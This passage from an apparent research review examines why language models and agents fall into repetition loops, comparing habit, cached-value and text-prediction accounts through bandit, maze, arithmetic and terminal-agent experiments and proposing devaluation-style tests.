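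Some of the evidence favours inference. The growth in copy probability depends on what the model learned from its training text, and further training with DITTO reversed it. In Miller's model, the growth is part of the update rule, so experience could not reverse it. But Xu and colleagues suspect that the model is too confident in its context and has learned a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words before. Such copying would not depend on other evidence, much like a habit.

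To test how far the inference is justified, one could compare the model's probability of producing another copy after n copies with how often the training text repeats again after n copies. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison. If the two matched, the model would be predicting correctly, and loops would be mostly the fault of the decoding rule. If the model's probability were far higher, the model would be copying more than its evidence supports.

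### Copies that someone else wrote

A language model becomes more likely to repeat a sentence whether it wrote the earlier copies or a researcher pasted them in. This differs from a lever-pressing habit, which a rat doesn't form by watching another rat press the lever.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)* describes a related experiment with a single choice instead of a repeated phrase. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Its later answers ranged over all ten, since nothing in the context recorded a choice. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of its answer probability on 8. When the researchers had the model pick an option by sampling and added that pick to the context, the model kept to it in about 99% of continuations. The two figures measure slightly different things,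 but they don't suggest that the model follows its own choice more closely than one stated for it.

One reply is that Miller's habit controller also learns from actions it didn't choose, and participants in the Unrewarded Habit task formed habits by following instructions. But they still performed the actions themselves, whereas a model can repeat text it didn't write.

How people learned a response can matter even when the response looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by hearing that shocks would follow. All three groups responded alike to a clearly visible face. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only heard about the shocks no longer responded. A language model with frozen parameters cannot have a hidden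 difference of this kind, because identical contexts give identical probabilities.

Because a chat model's context marks who wrote each message, an experimenter could test whether authorship affects a loop. The experimenter could place the same line twenty times in the user's messages or twenty times in the model's own replies. If the model were more likely to repeat the line when the copies were in its own replies, the loop would depend at least partly on what the model appears to have done. If there were no difference, the loop would be closer to imitation than to habit.

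### Persistence without repetition

In the mazes used by Pipis and colleagues, the model's second choice often stayed the same between visits, even though greedy decoding never selects it. Some of what looks like habit may therefore come from a fixed bias rather than repetition.

The same problem arises with people. Someone who orders the same coffee every morning may do so out of habit, or may simply prefer that coffee each time. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the number of past repeats and keep everything else the same. Xu and colleagues did this with sentences, Kim and colleagues did it with the word "purple", and both found that repetition itself had an effect.

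The maze result is therefore not evidence against self-reinforcement, but it limits how many loops self-reinforcement can explain. A transcript with hundreds of identical lines shows a habit-like process only if the earlier repetitions made the line more probable.

### Models trained with rewards

Many current models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. This training makes outputs that scored well more probable, but the parameters needn't record why they did, so the result is similar to a cached value. Such a model may loop on a phrase partly because similar phrases earned a reward during this training.

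Language models show self-reinforcing repetition before any training with rewards, so reward isn't necessary for it. In models that have been trained with rewards, value encoded in the parameters and repetition in the context could both contribute to the same loop, so a test has to vary reward and repetition separately.

### A devaluation test for a loop

Repeating the South Crater sentence earned nothing, so there is no outcome to devalue. A test needs a task in which the repeated output earns something. Suppose a model sends lines of text to a program, and the program prints how many points each line earned. The experimenter writes the first part of the record of lines and points, and can therefore choose how often a line appears and how many points it earns.

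The table shows how three such histories would affect a learner with a cached value and one with a value-free habit, both with a learning rate of 0.1:

| History of the line | Cached value | Value-free habit strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 copies, 1 point each | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 copies, half a point each | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 20 copies, no points | 0 | 0.88 |

If past reward drives the repetition, the histories with points should have about the same effect and the one without points should have none. If repetition alone drives it, both histories with 20 copies should have the same effect, and a stronger one than the remaining history. Nebe and colleagues separated reward from repetition in people in much the same way, but they needed several days of training, whereas an experimenter using a language model only has to change the text.

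The experimenter then adds a sentence stating that the line no longer earns points, lets the model continue without printing any more scores, and measures the line's probability. Any inserted sentence can weaken a loop by breaking the match with earlier copies, so in control runs the experimenter adds a nearly identical sentence that devalues a different line. The difference in the original line's probability between the two kinds of run is the effect of its value.

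The test for habit also requires a model that responds to value when there has been no repetition. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* has a suitable design for checking this. It gave seven models pairs of prompts for the same task, such as writing an essay, that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome then compared the two pieces of work. If a model's output doesn't depend on the outcome in a test like this, its failure to respond to value after twenty copies isn't evidence of habit.

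Lack of ability can also look like habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* warns that an agent pursuing a goal may still fail consistently because it can't do the task. A model that can't name another constellation may keep writing "Volans" even after being told that repeats are worthless. The experimenter should therefore check that the model can produce a good alternative when its context contains no copies of the repeated text.

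Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested a similar situation that didn't involve repetition. Two models had to choose one of six actions, only one of which had been set in advance as correct. Both models chose correctly every time when given only the fact that determined the answer, but at most 21% of the time when given only a prompt about which actions were generally likely. So models can follow a stated fact over a general tendency. But when Jia supplied the deciding fact from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it in 96% of trials. A model that stops repeating after the announcement may likewise be following the latest instruction-like sentence without weighing outcomes.

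### A contingency test and its predictions

In contingency degradation, the program keeps awarding points for the repeated line as often as before, but starts awarding them for all other lines at the same rate, so repeating the line no longer has an advantage. The program continues to print the scores because they are the model's only evidence of the change.

The repeats must also bring no new information, since repeating could be sensible if they did. *DeLoop (2026)*, a study of agents that call software tools, counts a repeated call as part of a loop only if it returns the same result as before. In its example, an agent searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the server it had found, so each search returned the same one. *Stop Going in Circles (2026)* counts only repeats of an action in the same state, because the same action can be useful once the state has changed.

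The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | More unrewarded copies | Model learns from a sentence that the line is worthless | Line repeatedly earns nothing | Every other line earns as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-free habit | More likely | No immediate change | Still more likely | Continues |
| Cached value | No more likely | No immediate change | Less likely | Gradually loses its advantage |
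| Goal-directed choice | No more likely | Less likely at once | Less likely | Loses its advantage |
| Prediction of text | More likely | Depends on how such texts usually go on | Depends on how such texts usually go on | Depends on how such texts usually go on |

As with rats, the announcement alone can't distinguish a cached value from a value-free habit, but the next two columns can. Text prediction is a harder problem, because in most stories a person who learns that an action has become pointless stops doing it. A model continuing such a story would stop too, even if it had no goal of its own.

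### Designs and cautions from psychiatry

Schulz and Scheuber address this problem more broadly. Researchers have described language models as anxious, depressed or addicted, and some have proposed testing psychological treatments on them. Schulz and Scheuber ask when such an experiment would be informative about people. They require evidence that the machine's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that the results match one theory of that process and not its rivals.

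They audited 43 studies against these criteria. Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy that hadn't gone through the same history, but no study of a machine trained on text tested whether the machine was merely extrapolating from that text. Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against rivals, and none was conclusive. Two language models coded the studies and agreed closely, but no human coder checked their work.

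One worked example is a devaluation experiment on compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did, and they knew less about which response earned which outcome. One theory is that compulsivity comes from weak goal-directed control, and a rival theory is that it comes from habits that repetition has made too strong.

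To compare the theories in a machine, the experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, with rewards for the right responses to cues. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The test itself would give no feedback. Schulz and Scheuber derive these predictions for an agent that keeps responding:

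| Theory | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of outcomes | Switching off the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little or none | Impaired | Doesn't make the agent stop |
| Excessive habit | Only the agent with long training keeps responding | Intact | Makes the agent stop |

They haven't run this experiment, and it wouldn't show whether a habit is value-free. They left out Miller's theory because it makes the same predictions here as excessive habit. Longer training also increases both reward and repetition, and the histories with different payoffs are meant to separate the two. For a loop, the number of copies in the context would replace training length.

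The column on switching off a pathway is the most useful for loops. If the model reads exactly the same text before and after the intervention, extrapolation from that text can't explain a change in its behaviour. A researcher could switch off induction heads or repetition neurons in a model that keeps repeating a worthless line and see whether it starts to respond to the announcement. But this works only if the network's habit-like and goal-directed parts are separable, which Schulz and Scheuber consider rare in current models. Induction heads also help a model pick up patterns from its context, so switching them off could make it worse at using the announcement. Lazaridis and colleagues come closest to such an intervention with their single-neuron edits, but they measured only looping and output quality.

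When text in the context causes a change, Schulz and Scheuber recommend having models from other developers read the same text and predict the result for both a person and a language model. If the predictions are correct, researchers can't use the experiment to distinguish a real change of state from the continuation of a familiar story. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a trauma, then lower after reading a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both the direction and the size of these changes.

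One recommended test for changes in the parameters uses a "told copy", an untrained copy of the model that reads about the training instead of going through it. A similar test for loops could compare a context that contains a line twenty times with one that contains it once and states that it has already appeared twenty times. If both raised the line's probability equally, a description of repetition would be enough to produce the effect. If only the real copies raised it, the effect would depend on the repetition itself.

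Another of their controls would suit the contingency test. Two identical copies of an agent take the same actions and receive the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on what it does. Schulz used this design to train sixteen pairs of small language models, and in every pair the copy with control over its rewards later learned a new task faster. The experiment studied control, not repetition, but it shows that researchers can separate the effect of a reward from the effect of having earned it.

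### Habit or deliberate persistence

Persistence can also be a sign of commitment to a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) encountered this ambiguity in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. In one task, a model had to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it could take. Psychologists use similar tasks to study motivation in people, and treat longer effort as a sign of stronger motivation.

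Language models can get stuck when a task calls for the same output repeatedly, so Everitt and colleagues note that one can't tell from the number of measurements whether the behaviour is habitual or deliberate. A model that measures a block fifty times may be trying to be accurate or may be stuck in a loop.

The usefulness of another measurement could help to tell these apart. Each measurement had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, which is 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging n measurements reduces this to 0.8/√n:

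| Measurements | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 cm |
| 4 | 0.4 cm |
| 16 | 0.2 cm |
| 64 | 0.1 cm |

The first three extra measurements remove 0.4 cm of error, while going from 16 to 64 measurements removes only 0.1 cm. An experimenter could run a devaluation test by announcing, after a varying number of measurements, that the instrument is now exact. A model that measures for the sake of accuracy would then need only one more measurement, and any after that would be worthless. If the model continued much longer when the announcement came after fifty measurements than after five, that would suggest a loop.

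The main measure that Everitt and colleagues used is less vulnerable to loops, because it scores results instead of effort:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result).

A model scores 0.75 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random choices would give 14 cm and its measured abilities would allow 18 cm. Pointless measurements don't make the tower taller. But the researchers excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare in the larger models, but excluding them could have removed some of the worst loops. In the completed runs, models often took too few measurements.

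### Telling a looping model to stop

The simplest test would be to interrupt a loop with an instruction to stop, or with the information that the repeated output is now worthless. Literature searches have turned up no experiment that measured the effect of doing this, although one may exist.

Some studies come close to testing whether an instruction can end a loop. *CANDID (2026)*, a system for agents that operate a computer, uses fixed rules to detect possible loops, such as two identical responses in a row or a recurring cycle of two to four actions. It then asks the model to confirm that its next action would continue the loop. This tests whether the model recognises repetition, but not whether an instruction ends it. *MIRAGE-Bench (2025)* gives agents a record of repeated actions, with no instruction to stop, and grades the next step. An agent scores 2 if it acknowledges the repetition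 and tries something else, 1 if it changes course without comment, and 0 if it repeats the action again.

Recognising a loop isn't always enough to leave it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains (2026)* describes an agent that had reached turn 71 of a task and kept writing "I am giving up" without doing so. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model that Lazaridis and colleagues edited also stated that it was looping, then started over. Both models wrote these statements themselves, so they were part of the repeated text. A user's instruction might be better at ending the loop because it would be new text from a different speaker.

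An experiment could insert a message after 5, 20 or 100 copies, either telling the model to stop, stating that the output is worthless, or saying something unrelated at the same length. The first two should be tested separately, since a model may obey an order without considering value. If the statement that the output is worthless ended loops after five copies but not after a hundred, the model would be behaving like a rat that stops pressing a lever for unwanted food after short training but not after long training.

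## Repeated actions in language-model agents

An agent's context contains its past actions and their results. The agent may therefore repeat an action because it worked or simply because it already appears in the context. Some experiments distinguish between these two explanations much better than others.

### The record as a set of examples

Suppose an agent has to find out which of ten coloured buttons gives the highest average reward. After thirteen presses, its context might end with "Step=11 Action=green Reward=0.3 Step=12 Action=green Reward=0.2 Step=13 Action=". Like the worked examples that people put in a prompt to teach a model a task, this text repeatedly pairs a situation with a response. People usually choose correct examples, but the agent's earlier steps may be poor choices written in the same format.

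The label "Action=" comes before every choice, so it can act as a cue. Yan and colleagues found that a fixed label reinforces whatever usually follows it, even when the words around it change. This matters for agents because tool results change between actions, so long stretches of an agent's record seldom match exactly.

An agent can also imitate broader patterns in its record, not just single actions. It may keep the same approach to a task while varying the details, or keep making mistakes if the record is full of them.

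An agent that presses green a thirteenth time may be repeating its earlier actions, or it may be reasonably choosing the option that has given the best rewards so far. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record in which the most frequent action is not the best one.

### When the frequent action is not the best

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) built such records using a multi-armed bandit with ten buttons, a standard test of learning from reward. Each button gives a reward that varies randomly around a fixed average between 0 and 1, and the player has to discover the averages by pressing. They tested models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters from Gemma 2, an older Google family.

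A program first made a record by pressing between two and ten buttons at random. The researchers then repeated the last action in the record up to 100 times and computed the probability the model gave each of the ten buttons. They did this for five buttons, with five starting records for each. The model hadn't chosen any of these actions, so the record couldn't reflect its own earlier preferences.

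They sorted the model's choices into three kinds:

- Frequent: the button that occurs most often in the record.
- Greedy: the button with the best reward among those already tried.
- Other: any remaining button.

Schmied and colleagues counted a button that was both frequent and greedy as greedy. Every time an agent made a choice in the frequent category, it therefore passed over a button that had visibly given a higher reward. They call this preference for frequent buttons frequency bias.

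The 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model, which is not far above the 10% expected from random choice among ten buttons. The larger model mostly made greedy choices.

The models also differed in how repetition affected their certainty. Schmied and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the ten probabilities,

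H = −Σ p · ln p,

which is 2.3 if all ten buttons are equally likely and zero if the model is certain of one. In the small model, entropy fell as the number of repeats grew, and the share of frequent choices kept rising. In the large model, entropy rose slightly with more repeats, so it became less certain of its choice.

The larger models still repeated themselves when they played freely. When the models could write out their reasoning, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only 65% of the ten buttons on average over 50 presses, and the small model tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They soon settled on the best of the few buttons they had tried and stopped exploring. The largest model's log could therefore look much like the small model's, with one button repeated many times, but reward explains much more of the largest model's repetition.

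Working out a better choice didn't reliably stop the repetition. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to use a standard method that adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often. In one version, the bonus is √(1/n) after n presses. A button with an average of 0.5 after 25 presses then scores 0.7, while one with an average of 0.4 after a single press scores 1.4, so the second is worth another try. The model correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time, but even then it chose the button with the highest average reward far more often than the one with the highest score.

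### Could a cached value explain frequency bias?

The small model's choices show that repetition can outweigh a visibly better reward. But a button that occurs more often in the record has usually also earned more in total, so total reward may partly explain those choices.

Suppose green has paid 0.4 on every press, and blue paid 0.9 on its only press. A player who compares averages prefers blue. Now take a learner with cached values that start at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. Its value for blue is 0.09. Its value for green is 0.08 after two presses, 0.11 after three and 0.40 after fifty:

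| Presses of green | Average reward of green | Cached value of green | Cached value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

From the third press on, this learner prefers the frequent button because it updates its estimates slowly, so it would show frequency bias even though it learns only from reward. Records in which the repeated button earns nothing would distinguish the two explanations, as in the devaluation designs for loops.

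### Training against frequency bias

Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to continue existing text. Models trained to imitate recorded behaviour have a similar fault, called copycat bias. The researchers therefore trained the model with reinforcement learning on many bandit problems. The model wrote brief reasoning before each action, and training made reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

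After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button half as often in records with up to ten repeats:

| Choice, with up to ten repeats | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 70% | 35% |
| Greedy | 22% | 30% |
| Other | 8% | 35% |

(Schmied and colleagues give the frequent and other shares, and the greedy share is the remainder.)

As the model chose frequent buttons less often, it mostly switched to buttons that were neither frequent nor the best so far. Trying such buttons is often sensible in a bandit task, since one of them may give a higher reward than any in the record. The model had become less repetitive, but only slightly more likely to choose the button with the highest reward in the record.

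With many more repeats, the share of frequent choices stayed high even after training, and entropy still fell sharply. Training on rewards can therefore weaken frequency bias, but enough repeats of the same action can still overcome that training. This matters for long agent runs, whose records can hold dozens of similar steps.

The results come from one family of small and medium-sized models, and the test seems to have measured each button's probability directly, without letting the model reason first. A model that can write out the average rewards before choosing might show less frequency bias.

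### Rigid choices after early wins

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested larger commercial models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The models played a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y in search of gold. The researchers ran 200 games of 100 rounds each for each model and decoding setting.

In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither choice was better. People split their choices almost evenly, but the models almost always started with planet X and then tended to stay with one planet. At a temperature of zero, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after about 3% of unrewarded visits, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

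Either habit or reward could explain this repetition. X gave a reward on a quarter of visits, so most games soon included a win on X, while a model that never visited Y had no evidence that Y gave rewards at all. Unlike Schmied and colleagues, Wang and colleagues let the models produce their own records, so the planet with the most visits was usually also the one with the most wins.

They then fitted a model in which only reward matters. It keeps a cached value V for each planet and chooses Y with probability

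1 / (1 + exp(−τ(V_Y − V_X))).

A large τ makes even a small difference in value decisive. In the version with equal payouts, the fitted learning rates were low, typically between 0.09 and 0.22, and τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. Their explanation is that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so an early difference lasts.

The fitted model may be incomplete because it has no term for a tendency to repeat the last choice. If a win counts as 1, a planet that gives a win a quarter of the time has an average value of about 0.25, and a planet the language model has never visited has a value of 0. With τ at 5, the formula then gives the familiar planet a probability of only about 78%, but DeepSeek and Gemini stayed with it after 97% of losses. A higher τ could explain the difference, and so could a separate tendency to repeat the last choice.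 Wang and colleagues propose adding a term for this tendency in future work.

Decoding also contributes to the rigidity. Two of the four settings used top-p sampling at 0.5, which usually leaves only the more probable answer when just two are valid, so a slight preference becomes a fixed choice. But decoding can't be the whole explanation, because with equal payouts the models remained rigid at a temperature of 1 without top-p truncation, and only a temperature of 2 loosened their choices much.

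In the other version, X was rewarded 75% of the time and Y only 25%. At a temperature of zero, the models chose X in at least 95% of rounds. Repeating earlier choices and seeking reward would both lead to X here, so the result is almost no evidence about habit.

### Conversational inertia

Unlike bandits, which have only a few actions and a score after each one, agents usually face a changing situation, where repeating an action can help at some points but not at others. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in eight text environments, including mazes, household chores, an online shop and puzzles such as 2048. They call a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies "conversational inertia".

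Wan and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they placed an agent at the same position in a maze with one of two planted histories. In one, its last four moves led straight to that position (left, left, up, up). In the other, it had moved back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had up to 60 moves to reach the goal, and the researchers ran 64 attempts. It did far worse after the back-and-forth history, although its position and the best route were the same.

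The planted moves continued to influence the agent after they were deleted. When the program kept only the latest six rounds, the planted moves soon dropped out of the context, but by then the agent's own moves had replaced them, and it scored only 3.1. When the program instead let the history grow to twelve rounds and then deleted all but the latest round, the agent scored 32.8.

This experiment separates imitation from the agent's situation well, but less cleanly than the bandit test separates repetition from reward, because the two histories may also have contained different information about the maze's walls.

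### Keeping less of the history

Wan and colleagues compared ways of managing the context across all eight environments. These are the average scores:

| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

(In some environments, the program capped even the "full" history. In 2048, for example, it kept at most 20 rounds.)

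Models tend to get worse as their context grows, whatever it contains, and this may explain much of the gap between full history and the other two columns. It doesn't as easily explain the gap between the six-round window and periodic clearing. Clearing lets the history grow from one round to about eleven before cutting it back, so its average length is about the same as the window's. Clearing still did better in all three models, though only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B. The agent seems to benefit from regularly getting a nearly empty record. When the program cut Qwen3-8B's history to six rounds instead of one, the score fell to 62.1, below the window's score.

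Wan and colleagues also had a model summarise the history before each clearing. Qwen3-8B then scored 68.8, almost the same as with clearing alone, so its gain seems to come mainly from removing the old rounds rather than from the summary.

Keeping the full history sometimes worked better. On ALFWorld, the household environment, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with full history, 54.5 with periodic clearing and 52.5 with the six-round window. It also did best with full history in the online shop. In ALFWorld, an agent may have to search one container after another for an object, so it helps to know which ones it has already checked. Removing old rounds takes away both the examples to imitate and the information in them, and the score reflects the net effect.

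### Training a model to ignore its history

Wan and colleagues also used the difference between long and short histories as a training signal. At each sampled step, they had the model choose an action twice, once with its long history and once with only the latest rounds. If the two actions differed, they trained the model to prefer the short-history action. They carried out the long-history action, so that the agent continued into the kind of poor situation it would need to escape.

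The method is a form of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With a_s for the short-history action and a_l for the long-history one, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(a_s)/π₀(a_s)) − log(π(a_l)/π₀(a_l)) ] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the short-history action, relative to the original model, more than it raises the probability of the long-history action. Both probabilities are calculated from the short history.

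The loss includes no reward, so the model never learns which action worked better. Qwen3-8B's score still rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history, from 64.9 to 67.4 with the six-round window and from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing. Its scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. The training made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, whose score with full history fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9.

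### Diagonal attention

Wan and colleagues looked for imitation inside the network by measuring which earlier tokens the model attended to as it wrote a reply. These attention weights can be arranged in a grid, with the tokens of the current reply down one side and those of an earlier reply along the top. If each token attends mainly to tokens near the same position in the earlier reply, the strong weights form a diagonal line.

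They measure diagonal attention as the share of attention that falls within five tokens of this diagonal, averaged over all heads in the last layer. As a conversation grew longer, the share of attention on the model's earlier replies rose, while the share on the user's messages, which carry the results of the model's actions, stayed about the same. Periodic clearing lowered diagonal attention by about 7%. Preference training lowered it by about 11% with short histories and 14.5% with full history.

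None of this proves that diagonal attention causes the agent to repeat itself, and Wan and colleagues say they don't claim that. Agents often write every reply in the same format, a line of reasoning and then an action, so corresponding parts of two replies may line up even if the actions differ. Clearing the history also leaves fewer earlier replies to attend to, which could lower the measure whether or not it reduces imitation.

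The preference training result is more specific, because training reduced diagonal attention more than attention to earlier replies in general. But training changed the model's behaviour and its attention at the same time, so either change could have produced the other. One causal test would be to block only the diagonal attention while the agent is stuck and check whether it then chooses a different action. The experiments that switch off induction heads in text loops work in much the same way.

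### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) describe recurring mistakes rather than the repetition of a particular action. A model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total:

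new total = previous total + number for the word.

The task required no planning and no knowledge from outside the context, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, errors would not have reached half of the runs until turn 69, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

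The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out whether length or earlier errors were responsible, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, controlled how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that an old mistake wouldn't automatically make later turns wrong. For example, if the record gave a total of 35 instead of 30 and the next word was worth 12, an answer of 47 was correct.

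The length of the history and the errors in it each explained part of the drop in accuracy. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but all became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

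The effect looks more like inference about the kind of record the model is continuing than a loop of repeated actions. If half the sums so far are wrong, whoever is doing them is evidently careless, so a good prediction of the next answer allows for another mistake. The models had to produce a new total in every turn, so copying an old wrong answer wouldn't explain most of the new ones. Reward can't explain the effect either, since the models received no scores.

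Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong, even when all of them were wrong. One possible reason is that these models had gone through reinforcement learning, which may have made them aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that the program removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned about a new turn.

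Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking them to check their previous total first helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled up the context, and accuracy later collapsed. Keeping only the latest turns in the context helped more. This works well for a running total, because the model needs only the last one, but it would fail on a task that depended on much earlier turns.

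Sinha and colleagues also read annotated logs of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on the researchers' reading of each log, and nobody removed the earlier mistakes to see whether the agent would recover.

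### Loops in terminal agents

A terminal agent works by typing commands into a computer's command line. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured how often such agents repeat the same or equivalent commands without progress. They report that an agent rarely recovers from a loop and usually continues until it reaches a limit on time or output.

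The entropy of the agent's actions started to fall tens or even hundreds of turns before a loop began, as its choices became more predictable. The researchers used this as a warning sign, with a statistical test to check whether the entropy of the agent's latest actions tended to differ from that of runs that didn't loop.

They tried two ways to intervene. Adaptive temperature makes the agent's choice of tokens more random. Summarisation replaces the agent's history with a shorter account of it. Both reduced the share of runs that looped:

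| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature cut the number of loops by about 14% in the first model and 40% in the second. Summarisation cut it by 8% and 30%, but preserved the success rate of strong models better.

The slow fall in entropy is consistent with self-reinforcement, since each repeated action should make the next a little more likely. But an agent running out of new actions to try would also become more predictable, even if its earlier actions had no influence on it. To show that the repeats themselves matter, researchers would have to add or remove them and measure the effect, as Kim and colleagues did with the word "purple" in speech models.

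The interventions don't show what causes the loops either. Raising the temperature can break a loop whatever its cause. Summarisation removes the exact copies, so it should work well if those copies sustain the loop, but it worked slightly less well than raising the temperature. A summary can still restate the agent's plan in other words, or omit that the plan has already failed, so the agent may try it again.

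### Lost information

An agent may repeat a step because its context no longer contains the result of the first attempt. In self-reinforcement, by contrast, the earlier attempts are still in the context and encourage another. The two problems need opposite remedies. Deleting more of the history, which can help with self-reinforcement, will make an agent repeat itself more if the cause is a missing result.

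Wan and colleagues ran 50 ALFWorld tasks 16 times each and found examples of both problems. Periodic clearing, which keeps up to eleven rounds, did better on tasks with a long chain of dependent steps, such as inspecting several places in turn. The six-round window did better on some tasks in which the agent had to give up a mistaken idea. In a fifth of the tasks, the two methods' success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

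Summaries can lose information too. Wan and colleagues examined 15 failed runs in which an agent searched the web to answer a difficult question. In seven of them, the summary left out important searches that had failed, so the agent had no record to keep it from repeating them.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate copying from lost information. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a long series of records and had to number each reply. Without interference, it made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's replies to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still ten ahead when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

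The context still contained every earlier record, so the model could in principle have recounted them, but it relied on its latest answer instead. When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before each new record, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs, even though the wrong number was still in its history. A statement of fact can therefore override the model's own earlier answers, at least if it appears at every step. Serval didn't establish whether a single reminder would be enough.

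Distraction, as well as a faulty record, caused numbering mistakes. When Serval added a block of irrelevant text before every step, the model lost count in all 20 runs, even though no one had changed its answers. The wrong number then usually persisted because the model relied on its own record, so distraction and this reliance can contribute to the same failure.

### Unclear feedback and missing exits

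A tool's reply can also lead an agent to repeat itself. In one ALFWorld task, the environment returned "nothing happens" after an action that had succeeded without a visible effect. In most software, such a message would mean the action had failed, so trying again was reasonable. The agent kept interpreting the message this way when it had the longer history, but was more likely to try something else with the six-round window. The unclear reply may have started the repetition, and the longer history may have made it worse.

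In another task, the agent got an unexpected result, decided that the task was impossible and kept issuing the command "exit" until the program cleared the agent's history. An agent with no working way to stop must produce an action in every round. It may then repeat a command because it consistently judges that nothing else is worth trying, and each "exit" in its history could also make the next more likely. The program around the model can also cause repetition by itself, as retries without a limit do in ordinary software.

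A log of identical actions looks much the same in all these cases, but each cause predicts a different effect if someone changes one part of the agent's context or environment:

| Main cause of the repetition | Change that should stop it |
|---|---|
| Lost information | Put the missing result back into the context |
| Unclear feedback | Reword the tool's reply to state what happened |
| No working way to stop | Add a stop action or a limit on retries |
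| Self-reinforcement | Remove the repeated actions but keep what they revealed |

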